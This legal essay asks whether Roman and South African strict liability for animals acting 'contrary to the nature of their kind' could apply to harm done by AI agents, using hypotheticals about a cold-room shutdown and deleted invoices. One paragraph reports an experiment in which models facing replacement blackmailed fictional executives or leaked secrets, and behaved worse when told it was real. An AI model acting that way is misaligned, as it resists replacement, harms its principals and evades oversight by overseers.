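# Strict Liability for AI That Acts Contrary to the Nature of Its Kind

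## Strict liability, animals and AI models: the background

Some legal systems make the owner of a domestic animal pay for harm it causes when it acts contrary to the nature of its kind, even if the owner took reasonable care. The rule comes from Roman law, and South African courts still apply it to dog bites. AI systems now raise a similar problem. They act with little supervision and mostly behave as people expect, but occasionally one does something harmful that similar systems do not normally do.

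Suppose a food wholesaler shares a cooling plant with the business next door and puts an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, in charge of the plant to keep the electricity bill down. For a year the agent does this sensibly, as hundreds of similar agents do elsewhere. Then one night it shuts off the neighbour's cold room, and the neighbour's stock spoils. The company that built the AI had tested it properly, and the wholesaler had given it clear instructions and checked its work, so nobody was careless. Someone must still bear the loss. Should it be the people behind the agent, because the agent acted out of character for its kind?

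Current English law would probably leave the loss with the neighbour. The law firm CMS, summarising the *UKJT consultation* on liability for AI harms, says that people usually bear their own losses unless someone else was negligent or promised a particular result. The main exception covers AI built into a defective physical product. The news site Legal Cheek highlighted the term "liability gaps" from *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The term refers to cases in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system has done.

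### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is a duty to compensate that does not depend on proof of carelessness or intent. Harm done by dogs that escape from a garden is an everyday example, and the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa decided such a case in *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020). Gerald Cloete, a gardener, was pulling a trolley down a street in Port Elizabeth when three dogs attacked him without warning. He lost his left arm. The dogs' owner, who was away at the time, said that he had padlocked the gate and that an intruder must have broken the locks.

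The judges doubted that there had been an intruder, but they assumed there had been when they decided the appeal. A properly locked gate would have been a good defence to a negligence claim, because locking it would have been reasonable care. Cloete's main claim was in strict liability, so the lock made no difference and the owner was liable.

Under strict liability, the court ignores how careful the defendant was. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that in American law the claimant must still show that the defendant acted and that the act caused harm which a court can redress. Animal law also leaves the owner some defences, for example that the victim provoked the dog.

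Reasonable people disagree about whether, as a matter of policy, a careful person should have to pay at all. Lord Nicholls summarised both sides in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a House of Lords case about a runaway horse. One argument is that anyone who chooses to keep an animal knowing that it is dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk. The other is that, unless someone was negligent, everyone has to accept the ordinary risks of the animals commonly kept in the country. The South African judges sided firmly with the victim, partly because a dog owner can probably buy cover for bites as part of ordinary household insurance.

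Legal writers have the same argument about AI. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a prominent line of scholarship would deal with AI harm mainly through strict or product liability. Vladeck, who belongs to this line, argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate such losses, because advanced systems fit so badly with the usual legal assumptions about a principal and an agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a more conservative approach, in which courts still require fault but treat evidence of how an AI system operates as a proxy for the fault of the humans behind it. This approach helps a victim only when a human was at fault, and in the cold-room case no human was.

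A rule modelled on the Roman one would fall between these positions. It would make someone pay without proof of fault, but only when the system departed from the normal behaviour of its kind. An *anomaly rule* is any strict liability rule with this kind of trigger.

### Two old families of animal rules

The Roman action against the owner, the *actio de pauperie*, goes back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code of law. Its main surviving text is a chapter of the Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of juristic writing. The animal had to act contrary to its nature (*contra naturam*), which Roman jurists took to mean, roughly, that a tame animal had turned savage without outside cause. In Scott's translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), the jurist Ulpian gives the example of a horse that kicks someone who is patting it, for which the owner is liable. If the horse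 kicks because somebody has wounded it, the claim is against the person who wounded it. The action did not cover wild animals. In *O'Callaghan NO v Chaplin* (1927), the Appellate Division, then South Africa's highest court, examined the action at length after a terrier bit a two-year-old boy at a house in Muizenberg, and found that liability was based on ownership. A textbook chapter on ZimLII, an online library of Zimbabwean law, treats the action as current law in Zimbabwe too.

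English common law treated wild and domestic animals differently. The keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did. The keeper of a domestic animal was strictly liable only if he knew of its dangerous tendency, a requirement lawyers call *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". This is nicknamed the "one free bite" rule, because an owner often doesn't learn that a dog bites until it first does. The *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules in England and Wales but kept much of their structure, with one set of rules for dangerous species such as tigers and another, which still requires knowledge, for animals such as horses. In *Mirvahedy*, something frightened a horse out of its field at night, and it ran into a car on a main road in Devon. The driver's negligence claim, which blamed the fencing, failed, but his strict liability claim under the second set of rules succeeded.

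The difference between the families matters for AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a new law on AI agents modelled on the Animals Act, with the user in the position of the animal's keeper. It also points out that if misbehaviour is random and sporadic, a user could hardly know that the agent was dangerous in that way. The Roman rule doesn't require such knowledge, but under a rule that does, the wholesaler in the cold-room case would not be liable, because it knew of no such tendency.

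Roman law also fits the subject because it dealt with harm done by those who could not be sued. Ulpian held that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason, and the action let the victim sue the owner instead. A related form of liability applied to slaves, whom Roman law treated as property. Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de pauperie*, explains that a slave could act independently and do harm but could not be taken to court, so the owner's liability made up for the victim's inability to sue the slave. It also seemed right that the owner, who had the use of the slave or the animal, should bear the losses as well as enjoy the benefits. AI systems have no legal personality either, and the Law Commission attributes many of the legal problems they cause partly to that fact.

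### Handing over the animal

The Roman owner could hand the animal over to the victim instead of paying, an option known as *noxal surrender*, from *noxa*, a word for the thing that did the damage. Klausberger thinks the idea began as revenge. A Greek law that Plutarch attributes to Solon required the owner of a biting dog to deliver it to the victim with a collar and a cord three cubits long, and provided for no compensation. The Twelve Tables added payment as an alternative, though they still named surrender first.

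Later jurists reversed this, making payment the main duty and surrender a way for the owner to limit his loss. Justinian's textbook for law students, *The Institutes* (trans. Scott, 1932), gives the reason for slaves, which is that it would be unjust for a slave's wickedness to cost his master more than the slave's body was worth. For animals, the effect of the cap depended on the animal's value. An owner would never give up a valuable ox over a small injury, so the cap didn't reduce what he paid, while the victim of a worthless dog might get only the dog.

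Liability travelled with the animal, so the victim sued whoever owned it when the case came to court, even if somebody else had owned it on the day of the harm. For the same reason, the claim ended if the animal died before the parties had formally joined issue.

Surrender has since fallen out of use in South Africa, and it would suit AI badly. Software can be copied perfectly, so a company that handed over its AI system could go on using an identical one. The market value of an agent that manages a cooling plant is also unrelated to the value of the food it can spoil. And if the rule that a claim dies with the animal applied to AI, a company could end a lawsuit by deleting the system. Still, the cap addressed a worry that owners of risky things continue to raise, that liability without fault may have no limit.

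### What an AI model is

Older AI systems followed rules that people wrote, so if one did something odd, an engineer could in principle find the rule responsible. Most of today's systems instead use a *model*, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called *weights*, often many billions of them. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. During training, a computer runs through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's outputs. Large language models learn this way from so much text that, by the Law Commission's account, a person reading day and night would need thousands of years to finish it.

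A *model version* is one fixed set of trained weights released under one name. When the company that trained it (the *developer*) releases a successor, the new version has different weights and behaves somewhat differently, even if only a digit in the name has changed.

*Fine-tuning* changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it write in a particular style. Developers do it before release, and other companies often do it afterwards for their own purposes, so several firms may have influenced how the finished system behaves.

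A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before any particular request. It does not change the model's weights. The wholesaler's system prompt might tell the model that it manages a cooling plant, should save electricity and must keep every room below a certain temperature. With a different system prompt, the same version of the model could teach algebra to children.

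An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or the controls of a machine, so that it can act as well as answer. *Operational Agency* cites a definition by Chan and colleagues, under which agents pursue complex goals with limited supervision and may take several consequential actions before a human intervenes. In the Law Commission's example, a person asks an agent to arrange a holiday, and the agent breaks the goal into steps, then searches for a hotel and books the flights itself.

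A *deployment* is a model version together with its instructions, tools and permissions in a particular use. The *deployer* is the business that sets it up, which in the example is the wholesaler. One version can run in thousands of deployments at once. Some let it only write text, while others let it spend money or switch off a compressor.

Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. The program that runs a model is fairly short and would look much the same for a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one. The difference lies in the weights, which are just numbers. Researchers can trace some of what goes on inside a model, but not enough to list in advance everything it might do. Lawyers and engineers call this the "black box" problem.

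People find out how a model behaves by testing it, much as one learns about a horse by riding it. In one experiment that the Law Commission describes, a developer gave 16 advanced models simple office tasks in a fictitious company, with access to e-mail and sensitive information. It then told them that they faced replacement, or that the company's aims had changed. In some cases the models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even when expressly told not to. Some behaved worse when told that the situation was real, which makes it harder to predict from tests how a model will behave in use.

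Results of this kind are frequencies, because a language model's output normally involves some chance. The same request can lead to different actions on different occasions, and rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a version does some harmful thing once in 10,000 runs, a tester who tries it 500 times has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. In a million tasks under the same conditions, it would be expected to happen about 100 times. A developer can therefore test with reasonable care and still release a model that will do something harmful in use, such as shutting off a cold room.

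### The elements of an anomaly rule

Under the Roman action as the chapter on ZimLII states it, a claimant must prove that the defendant owned the animal, that it was a domestic animal, that the claimant was lawfully present where the harm happened, and that the animal acted contrary to the nature of its species. Courts can be this brief about horses and dogs because everyone knows roughly what a horse is and how horses behave. With AI, both of those points need proof or definition. An anomaly rule for AI needs six elements:

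- A keeper, the person who has to pay. The *Animals Act 1971* gives this role to anyone who owns the animal or has it in his possession. With an AI agent, the developer may own the weights while the deployer controls their use, so the rule has to choose between them or hold both liable.
- An act. The harm must come from the behaviour of the animal or the AI system. Ulpian refused the action where a mule shed its load because the ground was uneven, and a cold room that warms up because a pump has burst is a similar case.
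- A class with which to compare the individual. For the wholesaler's agent this might be all language models, the one version, or only agents that run cooling plants.
- An expected disposition, meaning a standing tendency of the class to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. For dogs, common experience supplies it. For a version that has been on the market for three months, the evidence is mostly test results, and the developer holds most of them.
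- The circumstances in which the act took place. Bolting is strange in a calm horse and usual in a terrified one. An agent's behaviour likewise varies with its instructions and with whatever it has just read.
- The absence of provocation. In South African law the owner escapes liability by proving that somebody goaded the animal into the attack. The cold-room case would look quite different if a stranger had sent the agent a message telling it to cut the power.

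## What it means to act contrary to the nature of a kind

Horses kick, oxen gore and dogs bite. It may therefore seem strange that a court can call a bite contrary to the nature of a dog and make the owner pay for it on that ground. The result depends on what "nature" means, and lawyers have understood the word in at least three ways:

- On the *vice reading*, the harm must come from something bad in the individual animal, such as a savage temper.
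- On the *statistical reading*, behaviour is contrary to nature when it is rare in the group with which one compares the animal.
- On the *normative reading*, behaviour is contrary to nature when a well-behaved animal of that group would not do it, however common it may be.

The three readings often lead to the same result. They differ when an animal does harm in a way that is common among animals like it, or that has long been its own habit. South African judges have used the language of all three, but where the choice mattered they have followed the normative reading.

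### Ulpian's horses and oxen

In Scott's translation, Ulpian's first examples of animals that make their owners liable are a horse that has the habit of kicking, an ox accustomed to butting and an extremely savage mule. A few lines later he states the general rule that the action is available when an animal does damage contrary to its nature. He illustrates it with a horse that kicks someone for patting it, whose owner is liable, and a horse that kicks because it is in pain, whose owner is not.

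A horse that habitually kicks is a problem for the view that an animal's "nature" is its own usual behaviour, since kicking is what this horse usually does. Klausberger suggests that Ulpian wanted to make clear that the owner stayed liable even after the bad behaviour had become a habit. A stranger might not know of the habit, and it would be unfair to refuse his claim merely because the owner kept a dangerous animal.

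Ulpian's treatment of wild beasts supports the same reading. He excluded them from the action because they are naturally ferocious, so a bear that mauls someone is acting according to its nature. For a horse or an ox, the relevant nature seems to be its tameness. Klausberger reports that recent German and Italian translators read the Latin this way.

The English translations differ on whether the animal is compared with its kind, and the difference affects the modern test. Scott writes of damage contrary to the animal's nature, while Alan Watson's version has an animal moved by wildness contrary to the nature of its *kind*. Ulpian's Latin has only *contra naturam*, "contrary to nature". The words *sui generis*, "of its kind", come from the Glossa Ordinaria, a medieval commentary written long after the action was established, which took the phrase to mean harm contrary to the custom of the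 species.

Klausberger doubts that the Roman test set any standard of behaviour for animals. In Klausberger's view, the jurists were asking whether the animal's own wildness or something outside it caused the damage. If somebody stabs a horse and it kicks a bystander, the person who stabbed the horse caused the damage. Other scholars, going back to Jhering in the nineteenth century, think that the jurists were looking for a kind of fault in the animal. Klausberger replies that this clashes with Ulpian's statement that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong.

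The causal account explains the horse in pain well, but it is not enough to explain another case in the same chapter of the Digest. A groom was bringing a horse into an inn's stable when it started sniffing a mule. The mule lashed out, and its kick broke the man's leg. The jurist Alfenus advised that the groom could sue the mule's owner. The sniffing was an outside trigger, so attributing the damage to the mule requires some view of how much sniffing a mule should tolerate.

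### A mule, a stallion and a heifer

The early South African cases used the language of vice, though the behavior could be as mild as excitement about a walk. In *O'Callaghan*, the terriers in the maid's bedroom became very excited at the sight of a leash shortly before one of them bit the boy. Chief Justice Innes, writing in the Appellate Division, described the Roman action as covering a domesticated animal that acted "viciously or from inward excitement contrary to the nature of its class".

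Innes stated South African law more simply. As the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa later quoted it, the owner of a dog that attacks someone lawfully present is liable, unless the victim provoked the attack or contributed to the injury by negligence. That statement does not require evidence of the particular dog's temper or of how often terriers bite. Innes also wanted to keep out the scienter rule, which he thought would gradually enter South African law if liability depended entirely on the owner's fault. A serious inquiry into each animal's vice would probably have brought back much of the evidence used under that rule, since the obvious way to prove a dog's bad temper is to show what it has done before.

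Potgieter (1971) recounts the facts of *South African Railways and Harbours v Edwards* (1930) in *Solomon v De Waal*. A man in Johannesburg was walking past a wagon drawn by four mules when one of them kicked him. The defence blamed the noise of the traffic. The court had to assume that a draught mule would be used to traffic, so it held that the real cause was the mule's innate wildness.

The judge in *Edwards*, De Villiers, said that an animal acts contrary to the nature of its kind when its behaviour is not "usual with a well-behaved animal of the kind". The phrase seems to combine how often such animals behave in a certain way ("usual") with a standard for how they should behave ("well-behaved"). The court relied on what one may expect of a mule that people have put to work in a city, not on what proportion of mules kick when a street is noisy.

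In *Solomon*, the court had to choose between the two. In October 1969, Marlene de Waal was riding with a group near Eerste Rivier in the Cape when a stallion left the mares it was with and charged them. It lunged at several riders, then seized De Waal by the thigh, lifted her out of the saddle and dropped her. Witnesses at the trial said that a stallion with mares may well attack a strange male horse that comes near, and De Waal was riding a gelding. If the test had been what stallions tend to do in that situation, the owner's side would have had a respectable defence.

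Potgieter accepted that stallions do this and held the owner's estate liable anyway. People expect domesticated animals to control themselves, and an animal that fails to do so acts contrary to the nature of its kind. He saw no difference in principle between this stallion, the mule upset by traffic and a dog that catches fowls because it is hungry. For the dog he cited Jansen (1961), in *Maree v Diedericks*, a dispute over two dogs that had allegedly attacked fowls on a neighbour's property. Chasing hens is natural for a hungry dog in the ordinary sense of the word, but on Potgieter's view a dog that catches them still acts contrary to the nature of its kind.

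Potgieter relied on the authority of Johannes Voet, a Dutch jurist whose commentary on the Digest South African courts still use. Voet conceded that horses are apt to kick and oxen to gore, but pointed out that they also graze in herds under a herdsman without doing harm. To that extent they count as tame, and they act contrary to this tameness when their wildness breaks out. The argument gives the standard some basis in fact, because most horses don't kick the people around them most of the time, though a law that required them never to startle would be absurd.

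Potgieter also adopted an explanation from P. M. A. Hunt's 1962 article "Bad Dogs". Hunt thought the phrase had come to mean ferocious conduct, contrary to the gentle behaviour that people normally expect of domestic animals. He called this "an objective standard suited to humans" and said it was far more refined than whatever is literally natural to the species. Courts usually judge people this way too. They ask how a reasonable driver would have driven, and a defendant gains little by showing that most drivers speed on the same road.

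The vice reading lost most of its remaining support in a case about a heifer called Alicia. In *Loriza Brahman v Dippenaar*, Olivier (2001) describes a cattle sale at which Casper Dippenaar was standing in a pen with about 25 Brahman heifers. Alicia broke away from the others and charged towards his group. The men scattered, and one of them waved his catalogue to turn her. She swerved, ran into the fence, turned round and knocked Dippenaar over on her way back to the herd, breaking his leg.

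The breeder called an experienced Brahman farmer, who said he had often seen such conduct, in his own pens and in other people's, because Brahmans are nervous cattle. Olivier held that Alicia's conduct had to be compared with that of cattle in general, not with that of Brahmans, let alone with her own temperament. A heifer can therefore act contrary to the nature of her kind even when her conduct is normal for a nervous heifer.

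Inner causes remained part of the test. Olivier treated spontaneous behaviour and behaviour contrary to nature as two aspects of the same idea. On his account, an animal that is frightened, hurt or provoked into doing harm does what all animals would do, so its owner is not liable. But he added that a normal tame animal should withstand some outside stimuli, and that courts cannot always say in advance which ones. He quoted the legal scholar J. C. van der Walt's examples of reactions that the law still treats as spontaneous: a horse kicks after a horsefly stings it, reacts to the noise of a vehicle, or shies at a heap of stones. The horsefly example is hard to reconcile with Ulpian's horse in pain, unless the difference is that horses ordinarily encounter flies but not stab wounds.

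In Alicia's case, the lawyers speculated that the people in the pen or the background music had set her off. Olivier observed that the other 24 heifers had experienced the same things and had stayed calmly where they were. The breeder had to prove an outside cause and could not, so Dippenaar won. The court used the group's behaviour as evidence of what had set Alicia off. It did not use that behaviour to define what was normal, because proof that many Brahmans bolt would not have been enough to excuse her.

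### *Van Meyeren v Cloete*

By the time dogs attacked Gerald Cloete in 2017, the law was clear enough that their owner conceded the point on the first morning of the trial. In *Cloete v Van Meyeren*, Lowe (2018) reports that Cloete heard dogs running behind him before they pulled him to the ground in the street. A passer-by, Jacques van Schalkwyk, fought them off and kept them away from Cloete until they attacked Van Schalkwyk too. According to the appeal judgment, the police finally drove the dogs away by firing shots, and neighbours who came out thought Cloete was dead. He claimed just over 2.3 million rand.

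The dogs were Mischka and her two grown offspring, Zeus and Coco, all mixed breeds with pit bull features. The family kept them as house dogs, and they slept on the son's bed at night. They had never attacked anyone before.

Christiaan van Meyeren at first would not admit that these were the dogs that had attacked Cloete. After two of Cloete's witnesses testified, he conceded that he owned the dogs and that they had acted *contra naturam sui generis* during the attack. Lowe called the concession inevitable.

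If Cloete had needed to prove that the dogs had a vicious temper, their clean record would have helped the defence. If the test had been statistical, the defence might have called an expert to say that dogs of this type attack people fairly often. Neither argument helps when the standard is a well-behaved dog, which does not maul a man who is only walking past. The concession left Van Meyeren with his claim that an intruder had opened the gate, which failed because someone who merely opens a gate has neither provoked the dogs nor taken charge of them.

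Wallis, who wrote the judgment of the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, acknowledged that "an element of anthropomorphism" underlies the action, because it attributes to domestic animals the self-restraint that we generally associate with human beings. He quoted De Villiers's remark in *Edwards* that there must be "something equivalent to *culpa*", meaning fault, in the animal's conduct. He also repeated Hunt's account of the standard, nearly sixty years after Hunt wrote it.

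But Wallis based the owner's liability on the responsibilities that come with choosing to keep an animal, not on any fault in the dogs. Whatever one thinks of the anthropomorphism, he said, animals do cause harm, and people in South Africa choose to keep them for company and protection. Between an owner and a victim who has done nothing wrong, the owner should bear the loss. Wallis thought the case for this had become stronger since *O'Callaghan* because cities had grown and had more pets in them. He said people should be able to walk the streets without fear of dogs. He also pointed to the constitutional rights to life, dignity and bodily integrity, which he said the action exists to protect.

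This justification is broader than the rule. An owner's choice to keep an animal that can do harm does not by itself explain why the owner should pay only for harm that is contrary to the animal's nature. It is natural for a frightened horse to bolt, but the person it hurts is just as innocent, and its owner chose just as freely to keep it.

Paragraph 37 of the judgment is also in tension with Van Meyeren's concession that the dogs acted contrary to nature when they attacked. Wallis explains there that an open gate is no excuse because, if the dogs are "naturally vicious or dangerous, as appears to have been the case" here, the gate only gives that characteristic a wider opportunity to show itself.

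The normative reading can remove the contradiction. "Naturally vicious" describes these three dogs, while "contrary to the nature of its kind" compares them with a well-behaved dog, and a vicious dog falls short of that standard every time it bites. The same applies to Ulpian's habitual kicker. But the dogs had a clean record, so the only evidence of a vicious nature seems to have been the attack itself and perhaps their breeding. The court did not need the remark to decide the appeal, and the remark is probably best read as loose wording. It does show how easily even a careful judge can move between senses of "nature".

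### Is the test a fiction?

Several South African scholars think that the courts should stop talking about the nature of animals. Mukheibir (2021) collects their objections in *Barking up the Wrong Tree*. In the 2015 edition of their standard textbook on delict (the South African term for civil wrongs), Neethling and Potgieter argued that the idea of a "reasonable animal" is artificial because it treats animals as people. They also complained that the requirement is so open to interpretation that a court can classify any harmful conduct as contrary to nature when policy seems to call for compensation. The latest edition leaves this argument out.

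Knobel argued in 2011 that in the vast majority of cases the phrase is only a fiction or catchphrase for a standard that the law imposes on domestic animals, and that it carries traces of blame that have no place in strict liability. He would drop it and base the action on the risk the owner creates by keeping the animal. In their textbook, Loubser and Midgley similarly compare strict liability to a tax on an activity rather than a penalty for it. They also find the courts inconsistent, because some judges look for viciousness in the particular animal, some apply the standard of the reasonable animal, and others combine the two.

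The critics are right that the law imposes this test rather than taking it from zoology. No zoologist would say that a stallion guarding its mares is acting against its nature, and Hunt and the judges who followed him did not claim otherwise. But the test can still be predictable.

Lowe (2018), in *Kohl v Grobbelaar*, a case from a few months before the Cloete trial, quotes a textbook passage that defends the test on roughly this basis. The passage describes the rule as a conveniently flexible way to decide where the risk of injury should lie. On this view, the rule concerns uncharacteristic behaviour by a domesticated animal in a human environment, rather than the disposition of the individual animal or its species.

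In *Kohl*, a bull mastiff cross bit a five-year-old boy in the thigh as he sat on the wall between two properties. The dog's owner, a security guard who was asleep after a night shift, had repeatedly told the boy not to climb the wall. Lowe asked what one could expect of "the reasonable dog" in those circumstances and readily concluded that it would not attack a child merely for sitting on a wall.

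Most cases are probably about this easy. When a tame animal kicks, bites or gores someone for no apparent reason, the owner should expect to pay unless he can prove an outside cause. Lawyers can advise and insurers can set premiums on that basis. Van Meyeren's concession is some evidence that this works, since he contested nearly everything else but saw no point in disputing the nature of his dogs. The uncertain cases are mainly those with a modest outside trigger, such as the horsefly or the noisy street.

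The courts have not treated every injury as contrary to nature, either. In a 1930 case that Jansen quotes, the claimant alleged that a bull had killed his mother but did not say how. The judge refused to infer that the bull had acted contrary to its nature, because he could easily imagine a bull killing someone without doing so. Dropping the test would not remove the hard questions. Neethling and Potgieter's own textbook, in a passage that Lowe quotes, says that the main defences, including provocation, developed from the requirement that the animal act spontaneously. Without that requirement, judges would still have to decide which outside causes excuse the owner.

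However, the predictability depends on judges, owners and victims sharing a fairly settled idea of how a decent dog behaves. That idea comes from outside the law, from thousands of years of living with dogs. Where there is no such shared idea, the critics' worry that a court could call almost anything unnatural is much more serious.

### An AI agent that deletes files

Suppose a customer of an online storage company asks the company's AI agent to remove duplicate files from her account. The agent removes the duplicates but also deletes the only copies of two years of invoices. Nobody has told it to delete the invoices, and no outsider has interfered.

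Under the vice reading, the question would be whether something in this particular system made it prone to destroy files. An expert might look for a tendency by running the same request many times on the same version with the same system prompt. If the invoices disappear in one run out of 20,000, it is unclear whether the expert has found a vice or only bad luck. The customer would also need access to the system to prove her case, much as the victim of a dog bite would need to know the dog's history.

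On the statistical reading, whether an agent acted contrary to the nature of its kind depends on how often comparable agents do the same thing. When an agent asked to remove duplicates deletes the only copy of a file, the customer can recover her loss if only one in 5,000 comparable agents does this, because the deletion is anomalous. If one in three does, the deletion is ordinary behaviour and she recovers nothing. The company's defence would thus get stronger as agents in general got worse. The statistical reading is also too broad, since it can include very rare behaviour that an owner would welcome, such as an agent's refusal to touch a folder because it has noticed signs of a break-in.

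Under the normative reading, the question would be whether a well-behaved agent, given the same request and account access, would have deleted the invoices without checking for another copy or asking the customer first. Presumably it would not, and then it is no defence that many other agents make the same mistake, just as it was no defence that stallions attack strange horses. Frequencies would still be useful as evidence. If thousands of customers had typed the same request and kept their invoices, the company could hardly blame the wording, and the comparison would serve the same purpose as the one with the 24 heifers that stood still.

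It is hard to say what a well-behaved agent does. The court in *Edwards* could assume that a city mule is accustomed to traffic. But a court hearing the deleted-invoices case might find that the company's help page promises a confirmation step before any deletion, that a rival's agent deletes at once and keeps a backup for 30 days, and that the customer had never thought about it.

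## The class with which an animal is compared

To say how a well-behaved animal of a certain kind would act, a court has to decide what kind the animal belongs to. Suppose a Rottweiler called Bruno lives in a yard. A meter reader walks in through the open gate, and Bruno knocks him down and bites his arm, as he has done to two earlier visitors. Bruno belongs to several classes at once, and whether the bite was abnormal depends on which one the court uses:

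- Compared with Bruno's own past behaviour, the bite is normal. He does this to visitors.
- Compared with the behaviour of Rottweilers, it may or may not be. If Rottweilers that live in yards often go for strangers, the owner can say that Bruno is an ordinary member of his breed.
- Compared with the behaviour of dogs in general, the bite is abnormal, because most dogs bark at a meter reader and leave it at that.
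- Compared with the behaviour of domestic animals in general, the bite is abnormal, and so are some things that dogs do in a friendly mood. Dogs often jump up at visitors, while cows and sheep hardly ever do.

The choice of class matters less under the normative reading, where the question is how a "well-behaved" animal would act, but it still has to be made. People expect more restraint from a well-behaved lapdog than from a well-behaved guard dog.

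### South Africa: a well-behaved dog

In *Kohl*, Judge Lowe declined to consider what bull mastiffs are like, although the dog that bit the boy was a bull mastiff cross and Lowe had a photograph showing how large it was. He relied on a textbook example in which a Rottweiler bites someone. Courts compare the Rottweiler with a well-behaved dog, which does not normally bite people, and ignore the fact that a Rottweiler might. Lowe applied the same comparison to every breed, from pit bulls to Labradors.

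A South African owner therefore gains nothing by proving that his dog comes from a fierce breed. The Brahman breeder had failed for the same reason, when the court compared his heifer with cattle in general.

The textbook would go further and drop the species as well, so that courts would ask only what is uncharacteristic of domesticated animals in general. Lowe said this was probably right, but he actually answered the question of what a well-behaved dog would have done. The choice of class makes no difference for a bite, but it could matter when a dog knocks over an old man while greeting him, since that is fairly ordinary for a dog and very odd for domesticated animals in general.

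An animal's job is harder to ignore than its breed when choosing the class with which to compare it. Lowe quotes a remark from *Swart v Honeyborne*, a 1981 case about a watchdog, that even a well-mannered dog will not lie docilely on its back when something seems to threaten the premises it guards. Watchdogs are a class defined by work rather than ancestry, as are city draught mules, which the court in *Edwards* had expected to put up with traffic. Lowe thought the facts of *Swart* were different, presumably because a small boy sitting on a wall is not a threat.

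The owner also argued that the boy had no right to be on the wall. This argument failed, partly because the wall was a boundary between two properties and partly because the law presumes that a child under ten cannot commit trespass. The mother won on liability, with the amount of damages to be decided at a later hearing.

### England: other dogs of the same breed

English judges have much less room to choose a broad class. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, the keeper of an animal of a non-dangerous species is strictly liable only if, among other things, the harm was due to a characteristic not normally found in its species, or found only in particular circumstances. Section 11 defines "species" to include sub-species, and the courts have taken this to cover breeds of dog. In *Hunt v Wallis* (1994), the court therefore compared an allegedly unruly border collie with other border collies.

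Comparing an animal with others of its breed favours the keeper of a fierce breed. The bull mastiff in *Curtis v Betts* (1990) tended to react fiercely when defending what it regarded as its own territory, which was not unusual for a bull mastiff. The claimant had to rely on the alternative test, which covers characteristics normally found only in particular circumstances, because a comparison with the breed alone would have excused the keeper.

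Comparing an animal with its breed also raises the question of how to treat the animal's training. In *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police* (2000), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a police German shepherd called Jack. Jack's handler slipped while running with him towards a man who had fled from a stolen car, and Jack got out of his collar. Christopher Gloster, another police officer, was chasing the car's passenger nearby, and Jack bit him twice on the leg. Jack obeyed at once when the handler shouted "Leave". The trial judge found that nobody had been negligent.

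Both sides agreed that a German shepherd without this training would not have acted as Jack did, and that trained police dogs of any breed will try to detain a suspect on command. Jack was therefore a typical police dog but, at first sight, an unusual German shepherd. Gloster's lawyer argued that Jack's training was the abnormal characteristic the Act required.

Lord Justice Pill disagreed. In his view, the relevant characteristic was the ability to respond to training, which he called "the hallmark of the breed", and learning to bite suspects was only one form of it. He added that the answer should not depend on what proportion of German shepherds are trained, even if only a minority are.

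Lady Justice Hale, the only other judge, thought that Jack's training made him different from other dogs, including other German shepherds. She pointed out that people could train dogs to attack for anti-social purposes, and she was troubled by the case of police dogs that are off duty or retired. She still dismissed Gloster's appeal, because Jack, when loose, was not likely to do this kind of damage except in a very unusual combination of circumstances.

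Both judges compared Jack with German shepherds, but they disagreed about how to describe the behaviour. Nearly every German shepherd can learn to bite on command, but few have learned to. A judge can make almost any animal look normal for its class by describing the characteristic generally enough. Hale's description seems better, because a test that is too general would excuse nearly everything a trainer can teach.

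An earlier police dog case, *Livesey v Chief Constable of Lancashire* (1994), shows how much the English rule differs from the Roman one. An off-duty officer was exercising a German shepherd called Sabre in the fields by his house when it suddenly attacked him. He could not explain the attack and had never known a dog to behave like that. As the Court of Appeal of England and Wales later recounted, Mrs Justice Smith accepted that habits acquired in training count as characteristics. But the claim failed because the attack had nothing to do with Sabre's training, and nothing showed that he had a tendency to attack people without warning. The more unusual an attack is, the harder it is to attribute to a standing characteristic, whereas in South Africa an unexplained attack is the easiest kind of case for the victim.

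### Camels and elephants

A class also has geographical limits. In *Liability for Animals*, Mulheron describes a zoo visitor who was feeding apples to an Arabian camel when it caught his hand in its teeth and crushed it. The zoo's experts said that camels have no natural tendency to bite people and live everywhere under human control. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), the Court of Appeal treated the status of camels as a question of law that depended on the genus or class, not the individual animal. It held that the camel is a domestic animal "in all countries". The visitor therefore had to prove that the keeper knew this camel was dangerous, and he could not.

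Forty years later, in *Tutin v Chipperfield* (1980), a court held that camels are a dangerous species under the *Animals Act 1971*. The Act treats a species as dangerous only if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to cause severe damage. The judges in 1940 had considered camels worldwide, but the Act limits the question of domestication to the British Isles, where hardly anyone keeps a camel.

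Common law courts also disregarded the temperament of individual wild animals. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, a 1957 case reported by ICLR, a dog that somebody had brought into a funfair booth irritated a tame Burmese circus elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured a performer. The court judged the elephant by its species, so its tameness did not protect the circus from strict liability.

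### Who decides what horses are like?

In *McQuaker* the judges decided what camels are like. American judges have disagreed about whether to leave such questions to a jury. In May 2006, a father took his two-year-old son to a farm in Milford, Connecticut, that sold plants and boarded horses. They stopped at the paddock, and the father petted a horse called Scuppy. Without warning, Scuppy lowered his head and bit the boy on the cheek, taking out a large piece of flesh.

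Connecticut does not impose strict liability for horses, so the family sued in negligence. The farm argued that nobody had any reason to expect this particular horse to bite. Timothy Astriab, who ran the farm, said none of its horses had injured anyone in 28 years. But he repeatedly called Scuppy a "typical horse", agreed that even the calmest horse could bite, and said he had put up signs telling people not to touch or feed the animals.

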